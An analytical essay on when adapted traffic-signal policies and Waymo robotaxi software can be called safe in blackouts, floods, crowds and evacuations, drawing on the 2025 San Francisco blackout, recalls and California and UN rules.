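A company can also be right about its cars without giving outsiders a way to confirm it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that three weeks after the San Francisco blackout, a Waymo representative declined to tell the state how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Later that month, Waymo (2026) disclosed in a state filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The company kept the location and length of each stop confidential, so the city still could not tell which stops had mattered.

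### The argument for calling it safe

Laid out in full, the argument that adaptation from a prior policy is safe has five premises:

1. No live exploration took place.
2. The data or simulator represent the new conditions.
3. The adapted policy does well in them.
4. A policy that does well there will also do well on the road.
5. The policy arrives in time.

The conclusion is that the operator can safely use the adapted policy in the event.

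The absence of live exploration does not support that conclusion. A car can train in a simulator for years without hurting anyone and still drive into a creek on its first wet day on the road. However the policy learned, it will work on the road if the other four premises are true and may fail if any of them is false.

The premise that no experiments happen on real roads still matters because it protects people while the policy learns. The best objection to it is that an operator may believe it when it is false. SIGMA's controller, for example, keeps learning after deployment and samples its phases at random, so a city that installed it as a finished product would be experimenting on its own streets. The operator can prevent this by freezing the policy before use and recording which version ran.

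The four remaining premises must all be true. An operator who is 90% sure of each one, given that those before it hold, should be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9⁴).

### Objections to the other four premises

A simulator can't be compared with a flood that hasn't happened yet, but one way to check whether it represents the new conditions is to compare individual mechanisms once the event begins. If training covered two to five cars per ten-second green and the detectors now count three, the policy is within its training range for that measure. This works well for a concert crowd, where traffic counts describe most of the change, but badly for a flood or an evacuation, because ordinary detectors don't measure water depth or predict how many drivers will ignore a red light in the next hour.

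Doing well in the simulator means little if the score omits the harm, as travel time does in a flood. The developer can fix this by separately counting cars in the water and setting a limit on that number. If 300 simulated runs all stay within the limit, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three (at 95% confidence), or two junctions in a city of 200. With 30,000 such runs, the upper bound falls to 0.01%. Simulated runs are easy to repeat, so good performance in the simulator is the easiest premise to establish, but extra runs only make the developer surer of how the policy behaves in the simulator.

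When developers choose the policy with the best simulated score, that score overstates how well the policy will do on the road, even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose they compare 20 versions of a policy, all of which would really give a travel time of 200 seconds, and the simulator's error for each version has a standard deviation of 15 seconds. The best of the 20 will appear to take about 172 seconds. Developers can remove this bias by testing the chosen version again in a simulator that another team built, where its score should return to about 200 seconds. But if neither simulator models water carrying cars away, both will give similar, wrong results for floods.

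Waymo took 29 days after the May incidents to begin installing its new software and 42 days to reach the last car, while a flood lasts hours. A company can adapt between floods, so the real deadline is the next one, but the safety argument then depends more heavily on that flood resembling the ones the developers prepared for.

An adaptation can also miss its deadline because nobody realises in time that it is needed, as happened in the blackout. According to Waymo's filing, some signals were dark from noon, but requests for help did not clearly exceed their usual level until about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at 5:55. Those first five hours would have been long enough to tell the cars about the outage. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests.

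### The first use as a live trial

However carefully a developer tests an adapted policy, it will not have controlled traffic around real water until the first real flood. Its effects are uncertain, and the drivers have not agreed to take part. On this view, every adaptation ends in an experiment on the public, and "no live exploration" is true only until the policy is used in a real event.

Strictly, live exploration means trying something in order to learn from it, and an operator who expects the policy to work is using it for another reason. But the drivers bear the same risk whatever the operator's motive, so the objection is right about what matters. It also applies to a new roundabout or a new timing plan, though, and few people would conclude that cities should never build one. A better test is how much harm the first use can do before somebody stops it. If the policy causes h harmful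 events an hour at each of k junctions, and operators need t hours to notice and withdraw it, the expected harm is

h × k × t

Suppose a faulty policy sends a car into the water every ten minutes at each junction, and operators take 20 minutes to react. At five junctions, 6 cars per hour × 5 junctions × 1/3 hour = 10 cars. At 200 junctions, the total is 400. More testing should reduce the hourly rate at each junction (h), releasing the policy to only a few junctions reduces the number affected (k), and returning quickly to the old policy reduces the time the faulty one runs (t).

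### Silent running, staged release and going back

Engineers can use silent running to catch choices that are wrong whatever happens next, but not to measure the queues or delays the new policy would have produced. If the software in a car with a human driver plans a path between cones into a closed lane, engineers can record the error without letting the car follow the path. Similarly, a city could get real evidence from a single flood by running its flood policy silently while officers control the signals, and counting how often the policy would have opened a road that the officers had closed.

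Running a flood policy on dry days without giving it control can only show that it doesn't activate when it shouldn't. This is worth checking because most days are dry.

A staged release puts the policy in control of a few junctions or cars. Running it at five junctions for two weeks gives 1,680 junction-hours, in which a serious fault that appears on average once in 1,000 junction-hours has an 81% chance of appearing. A fault that appears only in floods will not appear if the two weeks are dry. Even a long period of use may not reveal a fault. Waymo's cars were back on motorways for more than four months before the incidents that led to the ban.

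Small releases also miss failures that depend on the number of cars, such as the overload of remote operators during the blackout. In the earlier hypothetical example, a trial with 20 cars would generate one request a minute, which ten operators could easily answer.

Returning to the old policy is a good safeguard if that policy was acceptable and the harm is reversible. A signal controller can switch back within one cycle, although the queue remains. When Waymo's cars entered construction zones again, the only sensible fallback was to withdraw them from motorways, because the May software had itself driven between the cones.

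### The harm done by not adapting

Refusing to use a new policy until someone has proved it safe also harms people, because the operator must keep the old policy or stop. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), from the agency that manages the city's streets and buses, gives examples from the blackout. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire while a dispatcher waited on hold for the company. A public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold.

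Some of those cars were probably waiting for remote staff to respond. Stopping was the cautious choice for each car, but it also delayed help for the people who needed the ambulance and the fire crew.

The operator therefore has to compare the adapted policy with a named alternative. Let H_good be the harm if the adapted policy works, H_bad the harm if it doesn't, and H_alt the harm under the alternative. Using the adapted policy reduces expected harm if the probability p that it works satisfies

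p > (H_bad − H_alt) / (H_bad − H_good)

Suppose an evening's delay would be 200 vehicle-hours if the adapted policy works and 600 if it fails. If the old policy would cause 300, the adapted policy has a lower expected delay when the probability that it works exceeds 75%. If actuated control would cause 250, that probability has to exceed 87.5%. An operator who is 80% confident that the adapted policy will work should prefer it to the old one, and actuated control to both. A developer who reports only the comparison with the old policy would leave out the best option.

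In an emergency, the threshold can be very low. If the old policy would cause harm equivalent to 550, the adapted one is worth trying whenever its chance of working is above 12.5%. The operator would then be justified in using a policy that probably won't work, but it would still be wrong to call that policy safe, even if it happened to succeed.

### Verdicts on the four test events

A city can reasonably call an adapted signal policy safe for the concert crowd if it prepares the policy beforehand. A concert mainly changes demand, which simulators represent well, and the city can check the simulation against counts from earlier concerts. The signals' fixed phases and timing limits still apply, so the most likely harm is delay. Because concerts recur, the city could use the adapted policy at one and actuated control at the next, and publish both results. It may find little difference, as Rodrigues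 and Azevedo did in their after-concert simulation.

Driverless fleets have not been shown to handle crowded events safely. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). The mayor wrote that stopped cars had brought traffic on key streets to a standstill and trapped the shuttle buses. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches. If both statements are true, success at one crowded event doesn't guarantee success at another. A cap on the number of cars near the venue would be easier to check than a new driving policy.

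In a citywide blackout, no policy can help at a dark signal. A few junctions still run on batteries, but their detectors may be wrong. Their traffic also arrives from dark junctions where drivers are negotiating who goes first, which simulators represent poorly. A city should not call an adapted policy safe at the battery-powered junctions, and should prefer a simple timing plan or an officer directing traffic.

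Waymo's remedy for blackouts, telling its cars which region has lost power, addresses the right problem, and the company could test much of it without a blackout. It could have the whole fleet send practice requests one night and time the answers. It should also publish how often cars choose wrongly at dark signals when no human checks their decision. The change is promising, but until then outsiders have no grounds for calling it safe.

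An adapted policy should not decide whether a car enters a flooded road, because current simulators haven't been shown to model the depth and force of water well enough, and one mistake can kill. A fixed rule to stop, with a plan for clearing the lane afterwards, is better. Once police have closed the road, managing the diverted traffic is more like managing traffic around long roadworks. An adapted signal policy could do this safely if the closure is one of its inputs and engineers have removed every signal phase that sends traffic towards the water.

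An evacuation with improvised lane reversals breaks nearly every premise of the safety argument. The old signal phases no longer fit the road, no simulator has the new layout, and there is no time to build one. Almost the only premise left would be that the policy does not explore on live roads. If the authorities planned the reversal years ahead, engineers could design new phases, reset the conflict monitors and train a policy on the planned layout, which could keep the policy within strict limits on conflicting greens. But nobody could tell whether it would move people out faster than officers with a fixed plan, because drivers' behaviour would be unknown. Officers should therefore stay in charge and follow the fixed plan, while the policy runs without controlling the signals to gather evidence. Driverless cars should leave the affected roads before the lanes change direction.

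### How authorities approve changes now

Companies in the United States do not need federal approval to install new driving software. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and recalls deal with defects that appear later. In the construction-zone case, Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on 8 June. Waymo owned all 3,871 cars, so it installed the remedy itself and had no other owners to notify. NHTSA's public record describes the new software in general terms and gives no test results. The public learns from such a recall that a company has changed its software, but gets little evidence that the change works.

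California adopted stricter rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as the most comprehensive in the country. The text of the rules, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, lists the changes that need advance approval, including driving in new areas, on new types of road or at new hours, adding a vehicle model, and raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph. A company also needs approval to remove a restriction in its permit, such as not operating in a certain type of weather.

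The list does not include new driving software. A company could therefore retrain its policy for floods and install it without asking the DMV, as long as the permit already covers the weather and the car gains no undisclosed function. This freedom has a good reason, since cars might have to keep running the faulty version or stay off the road during a mandatory review. The DMV has 30 business days (about six weeks) just to decide whether an application is complete, and Waymo's whole construction-zone remedy took about that long.

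For changes that do need approval, a company must normally drive 25,000 test miles and describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. If one mile in 10,000 falls in a severe storm, those test miles would include two or three storm miles. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies need only describe how their evidence supports the safety case, because the full evidence may be long and highly technical. The DMV can consult outside experts, but this falls short of providing evidence that any outsider can check.

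The DMV's stronger powers apply after something goes wrong. If a fleet's cars pose an imminent hazard, it can immediately restrict how many operate and where, when and in what weather they drive, as it did on the freeways in November. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo must now show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. So Waymo could install its June software without proving that it worked, but must prove that the next version works because the June one failed.

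The United Nations' vehicle forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on pass-or-fail tests. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. This requirement is directly relevant to whether a simulator represents the new conditions. The forum also prepared a parallel global technical regulation for countries such as the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, explains that the global regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking.

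An older UN rule, Regulation No. 156, covers software updates in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. Manufacturers need a certified process for managing updates, and must return to the approval authority if an update affects a system the authority approved. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must restore the previous version or reach a safe state. This requirement does not protect against a policy that installs correctly but drives badly.

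In the United States, the city or state agency that runs a traffic signal usually decides on its timings, and there is no equivalent of a driving permit. Engineers calculate a plan, often simulate it, check the yellow and pedestrian times against the standards, and then adjust the plan while watching real traffic. This works partly because a timing plan is a short table that another engineer can read, whereas nobody can tell from a neural network's weights what it will do with an unfamiliar queue. For a learned policy, an agency could instead approve the phases it may use, the longest red and the conditions in which it may run, and require a new approval whenever engineers widen any of these limits.

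### The dispute over proof of disaster readiness

Eight days after the blackout, Reuters' *Blackout exposes robotaxi emergency gaps* (2025) quoted two critics. Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators would be derelict if they did not now require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote staff, including backup for catastrophic failures. Both wanted extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. The blackout supports that idea, because the size of the fleet was part of the problem.

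San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which also licenses robotaxi services, for more specific measures. In its filing, SFMTA proposed that companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult the city about them and test them in joint exercises, on the road if necessary. Companies would also have to report the number, length and location of stoppages to local authorities. In July the mayor asked the state to go further and make companies prove they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns before they deploy.

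Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules in that proceeding. It called the outage a novel challenge, described the improvements it had already made, and pointed to its around-the-clock incident team. It also argued, fairly, that the count of 1,593 stops overstates the problem because it includes routine waits, such as those at congested merges. But its statistic that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself is less reassuring than it looks, because it would include a car that blocked a street for half an hour before driving away.

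Waymo's records differ from the city's even on basic facts. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand during the outage, while the city documented at least four such incidents and thinks there were more. With the confidential records, the city could resolve such disagreements and see which stops had blocked a fire station or a bus route.

Waymo's improvements deal mainly with power cuts, but the July fireworks produced similar blockages without one. This weakens the company's case that it can fix each problem after it appears. Even so, in August the California Public Utilities Commission's staff approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger operating area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

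Nobody can fully meet Koopman's demand, because nobody can stage an earthquake. But parts of an earthquake response are easy to test. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of a closed area within two minutes of an official message. During the blackout, one city employee spent 53 minutes on one call to Waymo. An unannounced drill could check whether companies meet the new deadlines. It could also measure how long the cars take to leave after receiving the instruction, for which the rule sets no deadline.

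An earthquake could also cut the communications that these rules depend on. California already requires companies to describe what their cars will do if the link fails. It would be more convincing to disconnect a group of cars on a closed street, send an ambulance towards them, and time how long the cars take to clear the way without help.
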